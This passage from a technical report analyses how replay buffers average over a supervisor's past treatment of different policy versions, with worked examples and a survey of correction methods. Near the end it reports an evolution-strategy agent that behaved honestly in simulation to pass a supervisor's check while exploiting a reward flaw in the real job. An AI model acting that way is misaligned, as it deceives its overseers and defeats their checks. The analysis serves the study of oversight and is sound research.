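Version 1 visited s less often than version 2, but it supplied 57 percent of the records of going left. The learner therefore values left at 6.9 and goes right. If the supervisor still treats the agent as it treated version 2, left is now worth 9.5, and the agent loses 1.5 on every visit to s by going right.

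The error also spreads to earlier states. With γ at 0.9, the learner values an unrewarded step into s at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, though it could be worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. More training on the same buffer doesn't help, because every record in it is accurate. One-step targets don't help either, because the intervention affects the first stored reward.

### How long the mistake lasts

If version 1 supplies a share w of the records of left, left overtakes right when

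5w + 9.5(1 − w) > 8,

which means that w must fall below one third. A full buffer drops version 1's data first, so this happens eventually, but the agent's own behaviour affects how soon.

Suppose the agent spends 8 percent of its steps in s and explores with ε = 0.1. It then goes left on 5 percent of its visits if it prefers right, and on 95 percent if it prefers left. Suppose also that the supervisor goes on stopping 5 percent of left moves, and that version 1's left moves are evenly distributed through its data. The table gives the number of steps before left's average passes 8:

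| Buffer | Agent avoids left | Agent goes left anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the latest million transitions | 340,000 | 121,000 |
| Never drops anything | 3,400,000 | 179,000 |

Avoiding left nearly triples the wait in the bounded buffer and makes it 19 times as long in the unbounded one. A large buffer therefore has a drawback here that the Atari experiments on buffer size couldn't show, because the games responded to every version of the agent in the same way.

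The opposite error, overvaluing left, corrects itself sooner. Suppose right earns only 7 and the supervisor has become stricter, having stopped 5 percent of version 1's left moves but half of later versions'. The learner values left at 7.6, although it is now worth 5. Because the agent now prefers left, it quickly collects new records of that move, and the average for left falls below 7 after about 56,000 steps.

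### Why an action override would not cause this error

If the supervisor had replaced left with right instead of ending the episode, a buffer of executed actions would record those steps as right, with a reward of 8. The remaining records of left would all show a reward of 10, whichever policy version produced them, so one-step Q-learning would value left at 10. Langlois and Everitt's proof covers even overrides that depend on the whole policy.

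The protection disappears if the buffer records the proposed action. Left would then seem to earn an average of 9 under version 1 and 9.9 under version 2, and the learner would again average over versions. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can treat an override as part of the environment only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. An override that depends on the rest of the policy does not fit into an ordinary decision process.

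### Two supervisors who would leave the same records

The buffer in the example doesn't show why the supervisor stopped version 1 more often. The supervisor may have relaxed over time, or may react to the policy and stop an agent more often if the agent tends to go left. Version 1 went left on 90 percent of its visits and version 2 on 25 percent, so both explanations fit the data.

They have very different implications for what the agent should do next. The table assumes that the reacting supervisor's stopping rate rises in a straight line through the two observed points, starting from zero:

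| Share of visits on which the policy goes left | Reward per visit if the supervisor relaxed | Reward per visit if the supervisor reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 25% (version 2) | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 47% | 8.7 | 8 |
| 100% | 9.5 | 4.3 |

If the supervisor relaxed, the agent should always go left. If the supervisor reacts, the best policy goes left on about 23 percent of visits, and version 2 was already close to it. If an agent took version 2's average of 9.5 at face value and always went left, such a supervisor would stop 57 percent of its moves.

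### What value learners do when the environment reacts

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses problems in which rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy as well as on the action. In one example, drivers cut in front of a type of self-driving car more often if they know it is always careful, so careful driving works less well as a known policy than it did in occasional trials.

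The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who fills a box according to what they expect the player to do. In the version Bell and colleagues use, an agent can take only the first box or both boxes. The first box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and the second always adds 5. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking only the first. Yet an agent that always takes only the first box earns 10, while an agent that always takes both earns 5.

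Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is among the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In the supervisor example, it is to go left on 47 percent of visits, which makes left and right each worth 8. The best policy goes left on 23 percent of visits, but it isn't ratifiable, because left is then worth 9.6, more than right, and a value learner would choose it more often.

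An agent with fading ε-greedy exploration can't settle at 47 percent either, because it always puts almost all its probability on one action. If it mostly goes right, the reacting supervisor leaves it alone, and its occasional left moves earn 10 each. The average for left climbs above 8, so the agent switches to left, and the supervisor begins stopping it. The average then falls until the agent switches back.

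Bell and colleagues saw this kind of cycling in a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the agent's action probabilities. The reward was 1 for a win and -10 for a loss. The agents valued each action at its average reward over their whole history, as a tabular learner with an unbounded buffer would in a one-step game. They oscillated between actions, and the oscillations grew longer, probably because an average over a longer history takes more new data to change.

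Value learners do better if they choose actions with probabilities based on each action's estimated value and slowly become less random. Such agents reached the ratifiable policy in many of the problems, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which they almost surely never converge.

Research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same dependence. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it creates, like the policy that goes left on 47 percent of visits. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates, like the one that goes left on 23 percent. The goal in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025)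 is to find a performatively optimal policy.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the environment responds to the policy in use, not to a mixture of policies. A supervisor watching an agent also responds to the policy in use. The mixing happens later, when the learner combines records from many policy versions in one batch.

### A learner whose past choices change its present reward

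Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give a small example of how averaging can change behaviour. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The Q-learners had a discount factor of 0, so they should have maximized only the current reward and always defected. But 10 out of 30 ended up cooperating most of the time, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

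The Q-learners used ε-greedy exploration and valued each action at its average past reward. In the runs that mostly cooperated, the averages for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. Defecting earns 0.5 if the agent has just cooperated and −0.5 if it has just defected, so −0.07 matches neither reward. Krueger and colleagues explain that successive actions are usually the same, which gives extra weight to the −0.5 for repeated defection and the 0 for repeated cooperation.

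To produce the effect, the researchers had to give each agent one artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and set the previous action to "cooperate". Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that averaging over an agent's own past behaviour can produce a lasting change in its policy, not that it usually does. The effect disappeared when the researchers rotated agents among copies of the game, so that each agent's choice affected another agent's next reward.

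### Labelling old data with its age

A simple remedy is to give the learner information about when each record was made. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tried this in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using teams of three or five agents in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one soldier and learned its own action values, treating its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates were also learning, an old transition showed how the environment responded when they played differently.

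The researchers added a "fingerprint" of two numbers to each agent's input: how far training had progressed and the exploration rate ε at the time. The fingerprint is far smaller than a description of the teammates' networks, but they argue it is enough because the learner only has to tell apart the policies in its buffer. Those policies form a single path through the space of possible policies, and the fingerprint marks a position on that path.

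Plain replay did better than no replay, even though its data was out of date. Adding the labels greatly improved the performance of networks without memory. The trained network gave the same opening situation a higher value when the label contained a low ε, which is typical of late training, when the team played well. Importance weights, which correct for the change in the teammates' policies, helped only slightly.

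Labels mattered less for recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier steps of the episode. With these networks, labels clearly helped teams of five but not teams of three. A recurrent network can partly infer the stage of training from what happens in the episode, for example from teammates acting at random. Even when a network was trained without labels, a linear model could predict ε fairly well from the network's memory halfway through an episode.

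In the supervisor example, a version label would separate the average of 5 from the average of 9.5. A recurrent network might separate them without a label, but only if something earlier in the episode showed which version was acting or how strict the supervisor was.

### Does a version label restore an ordinary decision problem?

If the state includes the policy version, a given state and action always have the same distribution of outcomes, as Q-learning assumes. Foerster and colleagues make this argument about teammates' policies, but add that including them makes the problem much larger.

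A new version of the policy has no data yet, so a table with one entry per version would have an empty entry for the version that acts next. The convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning don't apply either, because they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and each version acts only once, for four steps with standard DQN settings.

A network can extrapolate from recent labels to the next one. This works if the supervisor's behaviour changes smoothly during training, as ε and the teammates' skill did in StarCraft. It would fail if the supervisor reacted to a detail that a single update can reverse. Because of policy churn, the supervisor could then treat two versions with almost the same label quite differently.

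New data about an action accumulates slowly if the agent avoids that action. The learner might need about 20 left moves to tell a stopping rate of 5 percent from one of 50 percent. It would expect the supervisor to stop one of the 20 at the lower rate and ten at the higher rate. An agent that goes left on 5 percent of its visits to s would take about 5,000 steps to make 20 left moves. At one update every four steps, those 20 records would span 1,250 versions of the policy.

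*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) deals with missing data by assuming that the environment changes in a fixed way. Its method estimates how a policy's performance would have changed over past periods and projects the pattern forward. The method gave promising results in several test problems where the agent's actions contributed to the change. The assumption would fit a supervisor who relaxes at a steady rate, but not one who suddenly adopts a new rule.

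A policy label also doesn't change how the learner chooses an action. Suppose the learner knows exactly how the supervisor responds to a policy that goes left on 23 percent of visits. Q-learning holds that response constant, values left at 9.6 and right at 8, and chooses left. The policy then no longer matches the one on the label. By Bell and colleagues' argument, the learner can still settle only on a ratifiable policy. To find the best policy, it has to compare whole policies, taking into account how the supervisor would respond to each.

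### Retraining on data from several deployments

When an environment takes time to adjust to a policy, older data can be useful even though it is slightly wrong. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a grid world where a second agent can override the learner's moves. The second agent has somewhat different goals and adapts to the learner's policy over several rounds. Its overrides are part of the learner's environment.

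Rank and colleagues compared three ways of retraining the learner:

| Method | How often it retrains | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Every round | The latest round |
| Delayed retraining | Every third round | The latest round |
| Mixed delayed retraining | Every third round | All three rounds, with somewhat more from the later ones |

The mixed method settled on a stable policy fastest, and all three methods reached similar rewards. It was fastest even when the second agent adapted almost completely within one round, so that most of the older data came from an environment that no longer existed. Rank and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that the extra samples reduced noise more than the outdated ones added bias.

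This doesn't support pooling data from different policies, because the learner kept the same policy for all three rounds and only the supervisor's response to it changed. The older rounds showed a supervisor still getting used to the current policy, whereas a replay buffer also holds reactions to policies the agent has abandoned. The three methods also look for a stable policy rather than the best one.

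### Value functions that take the policy as an input

A learner can compare whole policies if its value function takes the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of its network, as an input. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes three such functions: V(θ), V(s,θ) and Q(s,a,θ). The simplest, V(θ), predicts the return of a whole episode. The algorithm plays an episode with slightly altered parameters, stores those parameters in the buffer with the return, and trains V to predict the return from the parameters. It then adjusts θ in the direction that raises the predicted return.

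If a supervisor reacts to the policy, each policy's return already includes the effect of that reaction. In the invented example, version 1 earned 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3 per visit and version 2 earned 8.4. V(θ) would value the two versions separately and give higher values to policies like version 2. That ranking would be wrong if the supervisor had relaxed over time, because always going left would then earn 9.5. An age label is suitable when the supervisor changes with time and a policy input when the supervisor reacts to the policy, but the learner may need both if both happen.

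These functions can make useful predictions about policies that have never acted. In a simulated swimming task, Faccio and colleagues stopped training V(θ) after 100,000 steps and used it to train new policies from scratch, without further interaction. The new policies had an average return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy seen in training. In a harder test, they used a fixed set of 100,000 transitions from many altered policies, the best of which had a return of 58. New policies trained using a V(s,θ) learned from this data reached a return of 237, but returns fell to 167 as the value function was trained further.

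The early successes came mainly from small policies. With deep networks, Faccio and colleagues got similar results only in the simplest environments, because the number of inputs grows with the number of weights. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022), the value function instead takes the actions a policy chooses in a small set of learned "probing states", which allowed for larger networks. Knowing how to act in three such states was enough to copy a nearly optimal policy in the swimming task, and five were enough in a hopping task.

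Faccio and colleagues also found that learning improved when they sampled recent policies more often. In some tasks, bad policies fail within a few steps, so the buffer soon holds many of them and a good policy rarely appears in a batch.

Bohlinger and Peters (2025) scale these methods up in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* and report results competitive with PPO and SAC, including on a simulated four-legged robot task. They also report that, at scale, the policy's parameters can grow without limit and the space of policies is hard to explore efficiently. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) brings the idea into modern off-policy methods that train a policy and a value function together.

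Faccio and colleagues tested their functions only in environments that responded to every policy in the same way. Bell and colleagues say that learning the value of whole policies would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but that it remains to be seen whether this is practical. No published test appears to have examined a large replay-trained agent whose supervisor intervened at different rates under different versions of its policy. The StarCraft agents come closest in scale, but their teammates changed, not a supervisor.

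An agent that compares whole policies may also learn to deceive its supervisor. In the task with a real job and a simulation, Langlois and Everitt trained an evolution strategy that learned to behave honestly in the simulation, which satisfied the supervisor's check, and to exploit the reward's flaw in the real job. Under the published rewards, this policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, compared with 1.8 for honest work.

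## Can a learner correct for the age of its data?

A learner can correct for the different actions its earlier versions chose, but the correction becomes unreliable when the old and new policies differ a lot. Practical methods therefore limit the correction or skip the most unusual data. None of them can use records of how a supervisor treated an old policy to determine how the supervisor would treat the current one.

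### Weighting old actions

One-step Q-learning needs no correction for old action choices, but a learner that uses later actions from the buffer does. Importance weighting multiplies what followed a stored action by

ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s),

where π is the target policy and μ is the behaviour policy. Actions that the current policy favours more than the old one did count for more, and actions it has given up count for less.

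In the earlier two-step example, old versions took the best action in the second state 60 percent of the time, and the average target was 5.4 instead of 9. The current policy always takes the best action, so that action gets a weight of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and the worthless one gets 0. The average target becomes 0.6 × 1.67 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 9. This correction requires the buffer to store μ(a|s), the probability of the action under the policy that took it, and DQN's buffer doesn't.

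When a return includes several later actions, its weight is the product of theirs. If the current policy chooses an action with probability 0.8 and the old one chose it with probability 0.1, the weight is 8. Three such steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. The old policy took all three actions about once in 1,000 sequences, while the current policy would do so about half the time. One sequence in 1,000 therefore carries about half the total weight. The weighted estimate is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. A sample of 1,000 sequences has a 37 percent chance of containing none with these three actions, and its estimate then leaves out what the current policy does about half the time.

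Nearly greedy policies make this worse. With four actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes its top-rated action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. If the top-rated action changes between two versions, the weight is 37 for the new top-rated action and 0.027 for the old one. Policy churn makes such changes common, even between neighbouring versions.

### Capping the weights

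Retrace, a method from 2016, never lets a weight exceed 1. Novati and Koumoutsakos (2019), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, use it in a form that builds each target from the one after it:

G = r + γV(s′) + γ min(1, ρ) [G′ − Q(s′,a′)].

V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state under the current policy, a′ is the stored next action, ρ is the weight of that action, and G′ is the same kind of target for the next stored step. The first two terms form a one-step target. The bracket measures how much better the outcome after a′ was than the learner had estimated, and the capped weight sets how much of that difference to include.

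The cap reduces the combined weight of the three actions from 512 to 1. It mainly affects how much the learner gets from each record. It doesn't change where the estimates settle, because once they are correct the bracket averages zero for every a′, whatever its weight.

This correction has a drawback when the current policy has moved away from the stored actions. If their probabilities fell from 0.8 to 0.1, each weight is 0.125 and the product of three is about 0.002, so almost nothing after the third action counts. The learner then uses nearly one-step targets. It avoids the bias of old behaviour, but it may also lose the benefit that n-step returns gave Fedus and colleagues' agents with large buffers.

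### Skipping data that is too unlike the current policy

Novati and Koumoutsakos's own method, ReF-ER, sorts the buffer by the same ratio. A transition is "near-policy" if

1/c < ρ < c,

and "far-policy" otherwise. ReF-ER has two rules:

1. The learner skips the gradient from any far-policy transition it draws.
2. A penalty pulls the current policy towards the stored behaviour. The penalty grows when more than 10 percent of the buffer is far-policy and shrinks otherwise.

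The limit c starts at 5, so the action with a weight of 8 would be skipped. The limit falls to 3 after two million steps and approaches 1 as training continues, which makes the updates increasingly close to on-policy learning. A skipped transition stays in the buffer, which holds 262,144 transitions, until newer data replaces it, so the learner can still use it if the policy moves back. Many of the changes in policy churn are reversals, so a filter based on age would discard some data that this one keeps.

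Novati and Koumoutsakos combined ReF-ER with three continuous-control algorithms and compared it with uniform and prioritized replay on simulated robot tasks. ReF-ER made DDPG more stable and greatly improved its performance, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

DDPG's one-step targets already take their next action from the current policy, so ReF-ER can't have helped by correcting old actions in those targets. More likely, it helped because its second rule keeps the policy close to actions covered by the buffer. This would reduce the errors on untried actions that Fujimoto and colleagues blamed for the failure of passive learners.

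The paper argues that if varied behaviour in the buffer were useful, ordinary replay would have beaten its method. That may hold for robot tasks with frequent rewards. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, Fedus and colleagues' agents did worse when they learned only from recent policies.

### When the log holds the wrong probability

When a supervisor can override an agent's actions, the denominator of the importance ratio should be the probability that the action was executed, including overrides. Suppose an agent would have chosen "stop" at a gate with probability 0.01, but a supervisor always forced it to stop. If the current policy chooses "stop" half the time, the correct ratio is 0.5/1 = 0.5, rather than 0.5/0.01 = 50.

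| Probability in the log | Weight |
|---|---|
| The old policy's, 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 |
| The override's, 1 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |

The first weight is 100 times too large because it uses the old policy's 0.01 probability of choosing "stop", although every visit to the gate ended that way. If a supervisor had stepped in at random on half the visits, the correct probability would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, by Orseau and Armstrong's formula for interrupted policies, and the weight would be 0.99.

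Caps and filters limit the damage here. A cap reduces the weight from 50 to 1, and ReF-ER skips the record. But neither corrects the error if the agent's policy hasn't changed. If the current probability is also 0.01, the logged ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the same as for fresh data. The correct weight is 0.01, so the forced action again gets 100 times the weight it should.

Even a correct log can't help with an action that the supervisor always blocks, because the buffer has no records of it to weight.

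### Why weights can't undo an outcome intervention

Importance weights compare how likely two policies were to choose an action. Using them assumes that the environment responds to the action in the same way under both policies, which is false if a supervisor ended episodes more often under one than the other.

In the earlier example, a supervisor stopped half of version 1's left moves and 5 percent of version 2's. The learner valued right at 8 and left at 6.9, although left was worth 9.5 under version 2. Suppose the current policy goes left half the time. Version 1's left moves then get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and version 2's get 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the weighted average for left is 8.3.

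This is closer to 9.5, but only by luck. The weights cancel the effect of how often each version chose left, so each version now counts in proportion to its visits to the state, and version 2 happened to visit more often. With equal visits, the average would be 7.25 and the learner would still prefer right.

A full correction would also need the probability of the intervention, both when the data was collected and now. If the log had included the supervisor's rule, the learner could weight each of version 1's unstopped left moves by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each stopped one by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The average would be 0.5 × 1.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0 = 9.5, which is correct. This is feasible if the supervisor is a program with a known rule. A person's chance of intervening is usually unknown, and the learner would also have to know how likely the supervisor is to intervene with its current version.

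Sampling recent data more often helps to the extent that it leaves out data from version 1. Resetting the network doesn't help, because the records stay the same.

### How policy age enters the theory

*Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* analyses weighted replay for methods that adjust the policy directly by gradient steps. Its weights compare only action probabilities. A complete weight would also compare how likely each policy was to reach the state, but most methods leave out that ratio because it is hard to calculate. Leaving it out is one source of the bias that the paper analyses.

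The learning rate in the analysis falls in proportion to k⁻ʳ, where k is the number of updates so far and r is between 0 and 1. If the buffer holds data from the last B policies, the main term of the bound on the bias is roughly

B / (k − B)ʳ.

This leaves out constants and terms that depend on how quickly the environment's state stops depending on where it started. With r = 0.5 and B = 100, the term is 1 after 10,100 updates and 0.1 after about a million. With B = 200, it is 2 after 10,200 updates. A fixed-size buffer therefore does less harm late in training, because smaller steps make neighbouring policies more alike. If the buffer grows faster than kʳ, the bound no longer limits the harm.

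Reusing old data can also make the gradient estimates less noisy. The method uses an old policy's data only if the estimate from that data has at most c times the variance of an estimate from fresh data. The variance of the combined estimate is then at most the fresh estimate's variance multiplied by c and by the average correlation between the separate estimates. With c = 1.5 and an average correlation of 0.5, that limit is 75 percent of the fresh estimate's variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 120 percent, so the rule no longer guarantees an improvement. The rule doesn't control bias, which the paper describes as difficult to estimate in practice.

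This theory applies poorly to DQN and similar value learners. It assumes that a small change in the network's weights causes only a small change in the action probabilities, but in a nearly greedy policy a tiny change can swap the ranking of the top two actions, and with it their probabilities. It also assumes that the environment responds to every version of the agent in the same way, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who treats some versions differently.

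### An update that needs old data

RDA2C, the method in *Policy as Data*, defines the next policy by an average over all past policies, so old data is part of the quantity it calculates. Most other methods compute an improvement to the current policy, using old data as an imperfect substitute for new data.

The quantity it averages is the advantage, A_k(s,a), which is how much better action a is in state s than version k's average behaviour there. The average is

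Z(s,a) = Σ d_k(s) A_k(s,a) / Σ d_k(s),

where d_k(s) is again the share of steps that version k spent in s. The next policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Z(s,a)/α), where α sets how random it is. Apart from the difference in visits, the oldest advantage counts as much as the newest.

In practice, a network learns Z from stored advantage estimates, and the buffer keeps only recent rounds. RDA2C did better than PPO on six of eight simulated robot tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. A version with a different critic matched SAC when both used the same batch size and update frequency.

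An average of advantages still mixes a supervisor's treatment of different versions, though it can lead to a different choice from an average of rewards. These are the accurate advantages for the two versions in the supervisor example:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average over the buffer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Right | +2.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

RDA2C would favour left, whereas the Q-learner went right. This is because the interventions lowered both version 1's average reward and its reward for left, and an advantage measures only the difference between the two. But left's lead over right is 0.5 when averaged over the data, compared with 1.5 under the supervisor's treatment of version 2. With more data from version 1, the average would favour right.

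### Language models trained on their earlier answers

*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers can take about 80 percent of the time in reinforcement learning for language models. Reusing answers could therefore save a lot of computation. Most reinforcement learning methods for language models learn no value function. In GRPO, a widely used one, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. There is no bootstrapping, so an error in one value estimate can't spread to others.

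Old answers still need weights, because an earlier version of the model wrote them. Multiplying the weights over a whole answer would be impractical, because small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) had become 1 percent more likely, the product would be about 21,000. GRPO therefore weights each token separately and clips the weights. Like weights on single actions, these don't account for how likely the current model is to have written the text before the token.

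A simple safeguard is a limit on age. ReFlow keeps only answers from the latest version of the model and the one before. At most half of each batch can be replayed answers, and each counts half as much as an unused one, so replay supplies at most a third of the total weight:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3.

Tian and colleagues measured training throughput 1.19 to 2.06 times that of other systems on mathematics problems, with similar final rewards. Part of the gain came from better scheduling and from moving processors between writing answers and training. In a separate test, they reused a fixed share of the previous step's answers without these safeguards. Learning slowed and the final model was worse even though the reused data was only one step old, so a strict age limit is not enough by itself.

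The best choice of old answers also varies between models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, trained models on 1,024 mathematics problems in three passes and replayed earlier answers to the same problems during the third. These are the average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Answers replayed | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 38.4 |
| Random | 30.6 | 35.4 |
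| All | 23.8 | 41.5 |
| Most recent | 35.8 | 42.3 |
| Highest reward | 28.4 | 43.6 |

Recent answers did well on both models, but even the latest stored ones were about 32 steps old on average, because each problem came up once per 32-step pass. Old and new answers also had to be graded in separate groups. When Li and colleagues pooled them to calculate the advantages, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 43.6 to 27.2, perhaps because each new answer's advantage then depended on how well an older model had done.

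RePO recalculates the rewards of old answers when it replays them. This made no difference in the experiments because the reward rule never changed, but if a designer changed the rule, the old answers would get rewards under the new one. This works because a stored answer is complete, whereas an episode that a supervisor cut short has no recorded ending to grade.

### Measuring drift instead of age

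To decide whether to replay a stored group of answers, Park and Chang calculate its drift, which is the average over the group's tokens of

(log π(token) − log μ(token))²,

where μ is the version that wrote the group. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling. If the log-probability of one token rose by 0.5 and another's fell by 0.5, the plain average would be 0, but the drift is 0.25. The learner rejects any group whose drift is above a threshold. Among the rest, it prefers groups with the most "headroom", meaning good answers that the model could still make more likely or bad ones it could make less likely.

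Age is a poor proxy for drift, at least over short intervals. Older groups passed the drift check less often, but accepted and rejected groups overlapped a lot in age, and even some of the youngest groups failed. The learner used groups one to seven steps old, 44 percent of them at least three steps old, while simple replay of the newest groups used only those from the previous step.

The evidence that the drift check improves the final model is weaker. On mathematics, Park and Chang report an average accuracy of 35.3 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for replaying the newest groups. But the five scores they list for replaying the newest groups average about 35.5 percent, so this advantage is doubtful. On tasks where the model searches for information, the averages were 35.8 and 35.5 percent, a difference within the noise. The difference was clearer with a larger model, 39.6 against 37.4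 percent, but each method was run only once. On one mathematics test, choosing by headroom alone did better than checking drift alone, so any gain isn't due entirely to the drift check.

The threshold also affects how much data is left to replay. In the search task, raising it tenfold increased the share of groups accepted from 6.4 to 40.2 percent. Raising it tenfold again increased the share to 94.4 percent, so the filter removed almost nothing.

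### When clipping silences old data

PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping the importance weight, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action's weight is above 1.2, or a bad action's is below 0.8, the sample has no effect on the policy. *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "utilization collapse", because the learner uses computation on old samples that teach it almost nothing.

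They tested this on simulated robot tasks with a learned value function. Reducing the number of parallel actors from 16 to 2 made the data much older. With 2 actors, 88 percent of samples came from policies at least 10,000 versions old, and 5 percent of action probabilities had changed by a factor of about 4.3 or more. With 16 actors, that factor was about 1.1.

Their method, GIPO, replaces clipping with a smooth reduction. It multiplies the weight ρ by

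exp(−½ (log ρ / σ)²).

With σ = 1, GIPO reduces a good action's weight of 4.3 to about 1.5, and no adjusted weight can exceed 1.65. PPO would ignore the same action. Over ten tasks with old data, GIPO scored 0.730 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.412 for SAPO, another smooth method, and 0.180 for PPO. The differences were smaller when data was fresh. Lu and colleagues used only one task, opening a door, to measure directly how many samples had almost no effect. PPO had a larger share of these samples than the smooth methods.

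These rules also treat the forced "stop" with a wrongly logged weight of 50 differently. GIPO's formula reduces the weight to about 0.02. PPO ignores the record if "stop" turned out better than expected. If it turned out worse, PPO doesn't clip the weight, so the full error enters the update.

### What each method corrects

The table compares how these methods handle three kinds of error in old data. It also includes age labels, which Foerster and colleagues added to the learner's input.

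| Method | Changed action choices | Action overrides | Outcome interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | No correction needed | No correction needed if the buffer records executed actions | Averages over versions |
| Importance weights | Corrects them, but with high variance | Corrects them if the log holds the override's probability and the data covers other actions | No correction, unless the log also holds the chance of intervention |
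| Retrace | Corrects them, but uses less of the record as policies diverge | As above, with less damage from very large false weights | No correction |
| ReF-ER | Skips actions whose probability has changed a lot | Skips some wrongly logged overrides, but misses those with a ratio near 1 | No correction |
| RDA2C | Uses old policies on purpose | Depends on how the critic estimates advantages | Averages over the versions in the buffer |
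| Age limit | Reduces the error if the policy changes slowly | Removes old overrides | Removes old interventions |
| Drift check | Removes answers whose probability has changed a lot | Misses overrides with a ratio near 1 | No correction |
| Age labels | Can separate old policies | Can separate periods with different overrides | Can separate past treatment, but can't show how the supervisor will treat a new version |
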